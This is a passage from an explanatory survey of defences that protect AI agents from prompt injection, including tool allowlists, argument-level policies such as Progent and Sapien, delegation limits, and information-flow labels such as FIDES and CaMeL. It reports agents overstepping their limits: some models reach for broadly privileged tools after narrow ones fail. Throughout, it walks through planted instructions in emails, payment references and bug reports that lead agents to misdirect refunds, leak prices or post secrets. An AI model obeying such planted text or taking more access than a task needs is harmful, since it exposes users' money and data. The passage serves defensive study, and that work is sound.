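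Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, studied which tools agents choose when there is no attacker. Each of their 544 simulated tasks came with three tools with narrow permissions and three with broad ones, and any of the six could do the job. For a question about the calendar, a narrow tool might read only the calendar, while a broad one could also read emails and files. The narrow tools returned temporary faults, such as connection errors, and the agent had up to five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a failure whenever an agent used a broad tool before trying every suitable narrow one.

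Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, failed in 64.9%, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet in about 2.6%. GPT-5.2 failed in 53 tasks. It picked a broad tool first in only five of them, and in the other 48 it switched to a broad tool after one or two narrow tools returned errors, and the PocketOS deletion also began with an error.

After ordinary safety training to refuse harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of unnecessarily broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A reminder about least privilege in the model's instructions reduced this, though less once the narrow tools had started to fail. Training aimed specifically at the problem cut Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%. Such training would reduce accidents, but it doesn't constrain an attacker who has taken control of the model.

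### A list of tools for each task

The simplest task-specific policy is a tool allowlist. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and lists the tools the task needs, and software blocks all others. Summarizing an inbox requires only tools that read mail, so a planted instruction to send money fails even if it persuades the agent.

The tool list for the refund task has to include list_transactions and send_money, and with those two tools a hijacked agent can send any amount to any account.

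Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tighten the list by changing it during the task. Their software hides a risky tool, such as one that sends email, until the task reaches the step that needs it and a trusted check has recorded an authorisation, such as the user's confirmation of the recipient. An email that hijacks the agent before then can't make it send anything. The protection fails if text that the agent reads can create the authorisation record. It also doesn't solve the refund problem, because nothing checks the details of the call once the tool is visible.

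### Progent: conditions on the details of each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes policies made of rules that each name a tool and set conditions on its arguments, such as the recipient of a message. A rule can allow payments to only one account, whereas a token's scope might allow payments in general. Software blocks any call that no rule allows.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

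1. The first policy allows only a search for that email, by sender and subject.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. A model therefore proposes rules that allow the agent to read mail, look up the Slack name and post a message.
3. The agent finds that the Slack name is "alice", and the model limits posting to that recipient.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The model might now propose a rule that allows this.

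The model that updates the policy reads the same untrusted text as the agent, so an attacker may fool both. Progent therefore separates updates that remove permissions from updates that add them. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. Progent accepts a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that every call the new policy allows was already allowed. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind exactly, makes the comparison. Any other update needs approval, from a person or from a rule set in advance. Step 3 passes automatically, but steps 2 and 4 need approval.

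Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools with ordinary tasks and planted attacks. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, even though every request for more access was approved. The rate was 2.5% with the initial policy alone and zero when a person reviewed the policies. Only 6% of policy updates asked for more access, which suggests such reviews needn't take much time.

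These attacks had to hijack the model before the policy mattered, and about 60% of them failed even without a policy. The 1.0% therefore reflects both the model's resistance and the policy's strength.

The refund is still hard to write a policy for because nobody knows the right recipient until the agent has read the transactions. If the first policy allows send_money to any account, an attacker who manipulates the updating model could get it to restrict payments to the attacker's account, and the solver would accept the change because it removes permissions. If the first policy leaves send_money out, every legitimate refund needs approval.

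### Sapien: rules that depend on earlier steps

Sapien, which researchers at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst released in October 2026, avoids this by stating in advance how the steps connect. A model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation. The policy can refer to results the agent hasn't fetched yet, much as a spreadsheet formula can refer to an empty cell. During the task, software fills in those values and checks each call.

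For the refund, the policy that Tiffany and colleagues describe comes to this in plain notation:

```
Step 1   list_transactions()
         save the result as T

Step 2   send_money(recipient, amount)
         only if T contains a payment from the past week
         with sender = recipient and value = amount

End
```

In this example, Dana paid the user £40 last week, and a stranger paid the user 1p with instructions planted in the payment reference. The agent's first call, list_transactions, is legitimate and puts both payments in T. An uncompromised agent then proposes the first call in the table, while a hijacked one might propose any of the others.

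| Proposed second call | Tool allowlist | Sapien | Reason for Sapien's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send Dana £40 | Allows | Allows | Matches Dana's payment |
| Send the stranger £900 | Allows | Refuses | The stranger paid 1p |
| Send an unknown account £40 | Allows | Refuses | T has no payment from that account |
| Send the stranger £40 | Allows | Refuses | Sender and amount come from different payments |
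| Send the stranger 1p | Allows | Allows | Matches the stranger's payment |

The policy has to tie the sender and the amount to the same payment, or the agent could send Dana's £40 to the stranger. It also allows only one refund, so a hijacked agent can't repeat it.

The policy can't resolve the ambiguity in the last row, where the user wrote "the person who sent me money" and two people had sent some. Sapien allows either refund, so the stranger could receive 1p while Dana gets nothing. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a later version could ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request before it writes the policy.

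Sapien has two more features for tasks that a policy can't fully describe at the start. If the user asks the agent to do the tasks on a web page, the initial policy allows only a visit to that page, and the model writes the rest after reading the page. Anyone who can edit the page can then change what the agent may do, but the user chose to take instructions from it. If a condition depends on meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, Sapien asks a second model a yes-or-no question. An attacker may fool that model, but its answer can't allow a call that the other conditions forbid.

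### A test that starts with a hijacked agent

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already chose every call the agent made, so they did not test whether an attack would persuade it. They measured security by whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that reached the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every yes-or-no check passed, and that any part of a policy written from text the attacker could influence allowed everything. They trusted only the model that wrote the first policy and the parts it later added from clean text.

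The researchers used two sets of tasks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks, most of which take no more than five turns. They paired each one with every attacker's goal in the same area, which gave 949 attacks. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks across 32 applications with more than 600 tools. It has no attackers' goals, so the researchers wrote one or two for each task, 212 in total. In one example, the user wants a walking route across a campus, and the attacker wants it to pass through dangerous construction zones.

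For each attack, they worked through these checks:

1. If the policy forbids a tool that the attack can't do without, the attack fails.
2. If the policy allows AgentDojo's own recorded sequence of attack calls, the attack succeeds.
3. Otherwise, a second agent receives the policy and the goal and searches for a way through. If it finds one, the attack succeeds.
4. The researchers decide the remaining cases by hand.

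The table gives the share of attacks that each kind of policy blocked. The ranges cover Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and each model wrote the policies for its own runs.

| Test | No policy | Tool allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash only | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
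| Toolathlon, 40 of those attacks, four models | 0% | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Allowlists do well on AgentDojo because the attacker often wants something unrelated to the task, which needs a tool that isn't on the list. On Toolathlon, the researchers wrote attack goals that misuse the task's own tools, and Sapien left 75 of 212 attacks possible. A stranger who sends the same email with planted instructions to thousands of companies resembles the AgentDojo attacker, while a supplier who knows that the purchasing officer compiles a weekly report is closer to the Toolathlon attacker.

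These percentages can't be used in the earlier estimates for 200 malicious emails, which assumed that each email had a separate chance of getting past the model's resistance. Here the policy either leaves a route open or closes it, so under an unchanged policy the 200th email can do no more than the first. But Sapien writes a new policy for every request, and a looser one next Friday could reopen a route. A hand check can also miss an open route, so the figures are careful estimates rather than proofs.

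### What the policy costs in finished tasks and time

With Sapien, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than agents without a policy. On the full Toolathlon set, their success rate was within 4% of the unrestricted rate. In the smaller comparison across four models, they completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy.

Many failures came from guesses about data that the policy writer hadn't seen. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed "London Luxury". Another check rejected a change to the user's rent because the request described the rent as a standing order, but the simulated bank had stored it as a single payment.

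On Toolathlon, agents using Sapien completed more tasks than agents using an allowlist, although Sapien's rules were stricter. An allowlist grants a sensitive tool for the whole task or not at all, and the model that writes it often leaves such tools out. In one AgentDojo task, an emailed to-do list required a reply. The model left the email tool off the allowlist as too risky, and the task failed. Sapien waited until the agent had read the list, then allowed a reply to the sender only.

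The main drawback is that tasks take longer. A Toolathlon task took 679 seconds on average with Sapien and 548 without a policy, an increase of 24%. On AgentDojo the average was 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 without. Writing the policy caused most of the delay, while an ordinary check on a call took less than a millisecond. An extra two minutes wouldn't matter for a report that runs overnight, but many users wouldn't accept it for a quick question about their calendar.

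### If the attacker reaches the policy writer

All of these results assume that nobody has compromised the model that writes the policy. Tiffany and colleagues don't expect that model to resist planted instructions, so they show it only the user's request and the tools' documentation. They also assume that the request really comes from the user.

Some of the attacks in earlier sections would break that assumption. In SearchLeak, the attacker's instructions replaced the user's request, so Sapien would have written a policy to fit them. If a company treated skills as part of the user's request, the policy writer would also read malicious lines like those in PromptArmor's test. An outside MCP server supplies its own tool documentation, so a company that relies on Sapien has to vet servers before connecting them.

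Even without an attacker, the policy writer can misread a request. A vague request, such as "handle my inbox", produces a policy that restricts almost nothing.

### The attacks that remain

Tiffany and colleagues sorted the attacks that Sapien's policies still allowed into three groups. The last column applies each to the supplier report.

| Why the attack remains possible | AgentDojo | Toolathlon | Example in the supplier report |
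|---|---|---|---|
| Harm lies in the meaning of a permitted action | 82.1% | 84% | The report leaves out a supplier's late deliveries |
| The policy is looser than it needed to be | 1.8% | 16% | The assistant overwrites another file in the report's folder |
| The policy doesn't restrict reading | 16.1% | None | The assistant opens a web address that contains a rival's price |

In most of the first group, the attacker put the harm into content the agent was supposed to produce, such as a message, a file or the final answer. As with the false supplier report, no fixed condition on a call can detect this. One AgentDojo goal, which only asks the agent to output a particular sentence, accounts for 36% of the successful attacks in that set. It involves no tool call, so a policy on tool calls never applies. The group also includes tasks in which the user told the agent to follow instructions in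 a document that the attacker could edit. Progent has the same limit, and Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on an agent's text and attacks that steer it towards one of several permitted choices. The next section covers a different approach to this problem, which limits the data that may influence an action.

Loose policies are the easiest of the three to improve. On Toolathlon, the policy often specified the folder for a new file but not the file's exact name, so a hijacked agent could change other files in that folder. One AgentDojo policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but didn't restrict the new recipient.

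Sapien often permits unrestricted reading so that agents can explore. That permission can be enough for the AgentDojo attack in this group, which only asks the agent to visit a web address that the attacker chose. Given EchoLeak and ReLeak, a policy for an agent that handles private files should treat any request to an outside server as sending data.

### Why code execution weakens these rules

A condition on a tool call's arguments works when the arguments show what the call will do. The recipient and amount fully describe the effect of a send_money call. But the only argument to a tool that runs any Python program is the program itself. A simple condition can't work out everything the program might do, so it can't decide whether the program matches the user's wishes. An allowlist of tools doesn't solve this, because an agent allowed to run Python can use it to do everything the forbidden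 tools do.

The published results mostly don't cover this case. AgentDojo has no such tools. On Toolathlon, the researchers denied every agent the Python tool and required Sapien's policies to restrict terminal commands, for instance to grep, which searches text. A rule that only checks whether a command begins with "grep" would still allow a second command on the same line.

Coding agents rely on terminals, and Copilot can write and run programs, so the 93–95% figure shouldn't be applied to them. Companies can replace a general tool with several narrow ones when they know what an agent needs to do. For example, if the supplier-report assistant needs to add up deliveries, a tool that totals one column would be enough.

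### Bounded Agents: limits that shrink at each hand-over

Sapien's test used one agent at a time. In larger systems, a coordinating agent may divide a task among others, which may hand over parts of their own work. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes limits that tighten at each hand-over. A scope here is a set of four lists: the resources an agent may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions it may not take (X). When one agent passes work to another, software computes the second agent's scope by combining the two:

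S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When one agent delegates to another, the second agent keeps only the permissions both have and inherits every prohibition on either. Suppose the coordinator of the supplier report may read the 12 files and the mailbox and may send email. It hands the mail to a second agent whose role allows it to read mail and edit calendars, so the second agent may only read mail. If a planted email hijacks the second agent, that agent can't open a price list or send email, but it can still return a misleading summary to the coordinator.

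The forbidden combinations cover sequences of actions that checks on individual calls can miss. Software records the session and can refuse an outside email once any agent in the chain has read a confidential file. Unlike Copilot Studio's connector groups, Muruaga's rule lets an agent have both abilities and blocks whichever action would complete the combination.

Muruaga also tested with a hijacked model, but less severely than Tiffany and colleagues did. Muruaga inserted AgentDojo's known attack call after the agent's first legitimate call, without searching for other routes. Across 609 pairs of tasks and attacks, the share that stole data fell from 75–100%, depending on the area, to zero. The share that destroyed data fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and the share that altered it fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded created unwanted calendar entries, which the rules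 couldn't distinguish from legitimate changes of the same type.

Task completion fell more than it did with Sapien, by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person who approved sensitive actions and by 13.9 points without one. Results also depend on someone listing every dangerous combination. On InjecAgent, another set of test attacks, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% succeeded.

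The evidence for several agents working together is limited to 99 scripted chains of two to eight hand-overs. All of them gave the expected result, which shows that the program applies its rules correctly but is weak evidence about real groups of agents under attack. The record also covers only one session. In one of Muruaga's tests, an agent read data in one session and sent it in another, and the rules allowed it. An assistant that runs every Friday and keeps notes between runs could likewise read data one week and send it the next.

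### Policies that people revise and policies that models choose

In most of Sapien's and Progent's tests, a model wrote the policy and nobody checked it. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of adding a human check. Its system, CoDA, works with diffusion language models, which draft a whole passage and refine it over several rounds. In each round, CoDA suppresses tool names, recipients and other values the policy doesn't allow.

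Cardei and colleagues compared two kinds of policy on AgentDojo. For the first kind, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote one policy per task, from the user's request alone and without revision. For the second kind, people revised model drafts over several rounds, partly with the help of trial runs. Cardei and colleagues present the revised policies as the best case, not as something a company could produce for every request.

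The adaptive attacker saw how the agent reacted to each planted text and rewrote the text accordingly, with up to 100 attempts per case. It never succeeded against human-revised policies in any of the four areas, with either diffusion model. With the main model, it failed against model-chosen policies in three areas but succeeded in banking.

| Banking tasks, main model | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Tasks completed under adaptive attack |
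|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 7.5% | 77.8% | 54.2% |
| Policy chosen by a model | 1.3–1.5% | 9.0–12.5% | 50.7–54.9% |
| Policy revised by people | 0% | 0% | 44.4% |

Adaptive attacks succeeded six to nine times as often as fixed attacks against the model-chosen policies. Progent's 1.0% came from fixed attacks, so it may understate how often an adaptive attacker would succeed. The human-revised policies also lowered the share of banking tasks that agents completed by about 10 percentage points compared with no policy. With the second, weaker diffusion model, adaptive attacks on banking succeeded 8.3–13.9% of the time under model-chosen policies, and policies from two of the three policy writers also let through 3.7% of the attacks on Slack.

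One published policy covers a task in which the user gives an account number and asks the agent to refund what its owner has sent. Claude Opus 5 allowed two tools, one that lists recent transactions and one that sends money, and fixed the recipient to the account in the request. CoDA's banking rules protect recipients and passwords but not amounts, so a hijacked agent could still send that account far too much. If the user had asked for a refund to "the person who sent me money", CoDA would have left the recipient rule off, because the request would have contained no account number and CoDA doesn't accept values that the agent finds during the task. Sapien's policy closes both gaps because its conditions refer to the transactions.

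A policy written by a model cost at most about four cents and took five to nine seconds to produce, while the revised policies took several rounds of human work. Nobody will do that work for each request to a general assistant, but a company could do it for the supplier report, which is the same request every Friday. A model could draft the policy, and an administrator could limit it to the 12 files and the officer's address and remove every tool that contacts an outside server. The assistant could then run under that policy each week. Reusing it would also avoid the risk that a model writes a looser version one week and nobody reviews it.

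## Tracking labels through the agent: information-flow control

A policy on tool calls can fix who receives the weekly supplier report, but it doesn't track the text that goes into the report. Information-flow control tracks that text with software that labels each piece of data the agent reads, carries the labels over to whatever the agent produces from that data, and checks them against each action's requirements before the action runs. Dorothy Denning set out the general idea in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). In her model, every value has a security class, and information may move only in the direction that an agreed ordering of the classes permits.

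### Two labels and a rule for combining them

An agent's data needs two labels. The confidentiality label states who may learn the data. The trust label, which researchers usually call integrity, states whether an outsider could have written it. In the simplest form each label has two values:

public ⊑ secret

trusted ⊑ untrusted

Data may move to a more restrictive label but not to a less restrictive one. A public price list can go into a secret report, for example, but secret prices can't go into a public report. Similarly, an outsider's email can't influence an action reserved for trusted instructions.

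Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also describe a more precise confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read the data. Write a label as (t, R), where t is the trust value and R is the set of permitted readers. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result has the label

(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t₁ ⊔ t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂).

When data from two sources is combined, the result is untrusted if either source is, and only people who may read both sources may read it. An information-flow control system can't reliably tell which parts of the input a language model used, so it treats each answer as derived from everything the model has read.

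The rule can prevent leaks even without an attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to reply to unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has written to ask about them. The permitted readers of any reply drafted from both emails are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could send him the reply.

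### The planted email and the price file

Costa and colleagues describe two rules that software can check before a tool call:

- Trusted action: the agent may act only if everything that led to the call is trusted.
- Permitted flow: the agent may send data only to people who are all on its list of readers.

An action such as deleting a file has to satisfy the first rule. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept a call to a tool that sends data if the call satisfies either rule.

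In the supplier report, the supplier's email is untrusted, and only the officer and the supplier may read it. The price file is trusted, and only the officer and the finance manager may read it. Once the assistant has read both, everything it writes is untrusted, and only the officer may read it.

| What the assistant tries to do | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the prices to an outside address, after reading the planted email | Fails | Fails | Refused |
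| Email the report to the officer, after reading the planted email | Fails | Passes | Sent |
| Delete a price file, after reading the planted email | Fails | Does not apply | Refused |
| Email the prices to an outside auditor at the officer's request, before reading any mail | Passes | Fails | Sent |

The software refuses the deletion because of the trust label alone, and the theft because of both labels. In the last row, the officer releases secret data on purpose, and the software allows it because no outsider's text could have prompted the request.

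### Checking a label once

Purview's rule for Copilot checks a file's sensitivity label only when Copilot collects material for an answer, so the purchasing company had to either hide the 12 supplier files or leave rivals' prices exposed. Flow control lets the assistant read both the prices and the supplier's email, and intervenes only when the assistant tries to send the result to someone who shouldn't have it.

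*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a yes-or-no gate and recommends adding flow control on top of least privilege. Flow control would have mattered in EchoLeak, where Copilot opened only files its user could open. Microsoft suggests treating links to any host outside an approved list as public channels. Under that rule, software would refuse to display an image whose address contained text from a secret file. However, it would have to check every route by which data could leave, including background services like the one in ReLeak.

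### FIDES: keeping untrusted text from the planning model

Basic information-flow control severely limits what an agent can do. Once the agent has read one outside email, the whole conversation is untrusted, and the agent can't delete, book or pay for anything until it starts a new one.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. For the supplier report it would work like this:

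1. The officer asks for the report. The request is trusted.
2. The planning model asks for the week's mail. The text of the emails is untrusted and would lower the trust of the conversation, so the software stores it and shows the model only a name, such as #emails.
3. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to list the price changes and delays in #emails. The software stores the answer as #changes and labels it untrusted.
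4. The planning model reads the 12 files and calls the mail tool, with the officer as recipient and a body that includes #changes.
5. The software replaces #changes with the stored text and checks the labels. The choice of tool and recipient came from a trusted conversation, so the message goes out.

The planted instruction reaches only the second model. It can make the list of changes false, but it can't add a recipient or open another file.

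In some tasks, the next step depends on what an email says. The planning model can open #emails, which makes the rest of the conversation untrusted, or it can send the second model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether any supplier has announced a delay. A yes or no carries one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. An attacker could still make the answer wrong and trigger a needless search of the delivery records.

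Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks and attacks used to test Progent and Sapien. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. When untrusted text was hidden but labels weren't checked, 21 succeeded, because the planning model could still open the hidden text and obey it. With label checks, none succeeded. That count excludes cases that AgentDojo scored as successes but the researchers did not, including attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. An attack that only produced a false supplier report would be excluded for this reason.

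The share of tasks that agents completed, without any attack, shows what the checks cost and how much of it FIDES recovers.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the trust label forbids. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks because GPT-4o handled the stored names badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

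### Labels in developers' tools

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for programmers, as an experimental feature in 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) works through an attack much like Invariant Labs' on GitHub. A public bug report tells an agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. The agent may read the file, but the contents are private and the comment tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment. If the bug report had told the agent to overwrite a file, the trust label would have triggered the block, because the file-writing tool cannot run after the agent has read untrusted text.

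GitHub's MCP server can now attach such labels to its results. Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental checks to Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, but the checks cover only some tools.

### CaMeL: a plan written before anyone's mail is read

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. It builds on a design that Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed, with one model that has tools and another that reads untrusted text. In CaMeL the first model sees only the user's request and writes a complete program from it. For the supplier report, the program might be:

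```
mail    = read_mail("this week")
changes = reader("List price changes and delays", mail)
prices  = read_files(supplier_files)
report  = reader("Write the weekly report", prices, changes)
send_mail(to = officer, body = report)
```

The second model, here called the reader, has no tools. A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a short policy function that checks the tags and allows or denies the call. Text in the emails can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step. FIDES is more flexible because its planning model can choose the next step after seeing some results.

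The tags matter because a correct program can still pass along an attacker's data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the DeepMind researchers with finding this flaw in the earlier design. Suppose the officer asks the assistant to send a form to the address in the supplier's email. An instruction planted in the email can make the reading model return a different address, and the program then sends the form there with its steps unchanged. CaMeL tags the address as coming from the email, so a policy can block the call or require the officer's approval.

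These tags can disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) connected three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents followed their programs. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planning model treated the request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan.

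Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data to the next agent through separate channels. Across five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL on its own, and 0.0% with the separate channels. They had switched off CaMeL's policy functions, so these figures measure only the effect of splitting planning from reading. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

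CaMeL also checks each call only when it happens, so a long task may fail at its last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before it runs, using rules such as "no computer may be cut off from the network without approval". If the program could break a rule, the planning model receives an example of how that could happen and can revise the program.

### What the checks cost in SPA

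*SPA*, a research system (Girrens and Wang, August 2026), gives the clearest measure of what the labels add. In SPA, a model writes the whole plan once, before any tool runs. Software then computes the labels for each step and rejects the plan if any step breaks a rule. The model gets no second try, so neither refusals nor tool results can influence a new plan.

No attack succeeded in 949 AgentDojo runs with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The label check stopped about 53% of all runs, typically because the plan passed untrusted data to an action that required trusted data.

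Without label checks, the same system had stopped all but four (0.4%) of the 949 attacks, because its planning model never saw a tool's output. On these figures, the labels prevented four attacks and reduced completed work by 24 percentage points. This comparison probably understates the labels' value, because the test used fixed instructions planted in tool results, which a plan written in advance mostly ignores. An attacker who only changes the account number on an invoice needs no instruction, and a fixed plan without labels would send the payment to the attacker's account.

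Labels also help when an agent keeps notes between sessions, a case Muruaga's limits did not cover. SPA stores each result with its label. If the assistant saves a supplier's invoice on Monday, the account number on it is still labeled untrusted when the officer asks the assistant on Tuesday to pay the invoice. On a version of AgentDojo with several requests per session, attacks succeeded in 0.2% of runs. Girrens and Wang note that AgentDojo counted two runs as successful attacks although SPA had rejected the plan, and that the benchmark only weakly tests attacks stored in an agent's memory for later.

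### Planning for fewer approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, object to judging information-flow control only by how many tasks agents complete. Agents such as GitHub Copilot already ask a person before consequential actions. A fair comparison would also count those requests, because an agent that tracks labels needs to ask only when a tool call would break a rule.

Their February 2026 system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the planning model which rules apply to each tool. Before the model opens hidden text, it has to explain why it needs to and list the actions it expects to take afterwards. On AgentDojo with o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals on average across all completed tasks and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and completed 75.7%. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without asking for approval, compared with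 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action.

Part of the saving comes from asking the user to vouch for a source of instructions instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the agent can ask the user to vouch for the email once, and the software then treats it as trusted, so the user doesn't have to approve ten separate actions. This suits an officer who already approves 2,000 messages a year. However, one mistaken approval then covers everything the email asks for, and the officer has to spot a planted instruction in a long text, where before they might have noticed a strange recipient. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) points out that an attacker can also hide the instruction in white text on a white background.

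In these tests, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people approve every legitimate request and refuse every attack. They leave the design of the approval screen to later work but suggest it could show where the data came from.

### Who decides when data may leave

Under strict label tracking, restrictions only accumulate. A report that draws on ten files can be read only by people allowed to read all ten, and after a few rounds there may be no one allowed to read the result. Every practical system therefore needs exceptions. Endorsement lets untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose, as when the user vouches for an email. Declassification lets secret data go to people who could not otherwise read it.

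Declassification is harder because whether to release information depends on the recipient and the moment. The finance manager may want an auditor to see last year's prices but not this week's. Prudentia therefore leaves declassification out and asks about each message instead. *Agent libOS* (2026) limits each release to one sender, one recipient, one exact text and a single use, but nothing controls what the recipient does with the text afterwards.

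*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) instead gives the decision to a separate model, which compares the proposed message with the protected records and permits it only if the two are unrelated in meaning. This could catch a paraphrase such as the "northern site" summary. But the guarantee then depends on a model's judgement again, and an attacker can influence the message being judged. Agent libOS uses such models only to block a release or refer it to a person, which seems safer.

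An agent's actions can leak information even when its messages contain no secrets. If an assistant orders from a supplier's web shop only when that supplier undercuts a rival, the supplier can infer from an order that the rival charges more. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks, since blocking every inference of this kind would stop most useful work. SPA tracks them by giving each step the label of any condition it depends on, which is one reason it refuses so much. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), refusals can also leak information, because an attacker can learn about the protected data from the details of a blocked request, though not from the name of the blocked tool.

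### Labels that are wrong from the start

The software follows the labels it is given, so a wrong label at the source defeats every later check. In their test, Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks use, but a company doesn't know in advance where an attack will arrive. The test's result of zero therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, and it is little evidence of how often a company would get them right.

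Microsoft's Agent Framework treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, the least restrictive combination, and Microsoft has asked developers whether this default should change. *APPA* (2026) is more cautious. It records which sources have no label and allows a call only if it would also pass with the labels filled in.

Labels based on location cause errors that are harder to notice. GitHub's server marks everything from a private repository as trusted, although someone may have pasted a customer's message there. The purchasing company would make the same mistake if it trusted all of SharePoint, because suppliers wrote some of the price lists stored there. But if it marked those lists as untrusted, the assistant couldn't act on a price without asking someone. Bhattarai and Vu call this over-tainting and propose explicit, logged release steps to recover the lost usefulness.

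### False content in a permitted message

Correct labels don't stop a false supplier report either, because the officer is allowed to read it. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that causes the agent to produce an empty summary. A stricter rule could also require a trusted message body, but then the report couldn't mention the suppliers' emails.

The label could still be useful to the officer. In FIDES the list of changes remains marked as untrusted inside the finished report, so a mail program that understood the labels could shade those lines and name the supplier whose email they came from. Conditional Access, connector lists and task policies keep no such record. If the officer saw that only a competitor's email called a supplier's deliveries "unreliable", they would probably check the delivery records before awarding the contract.
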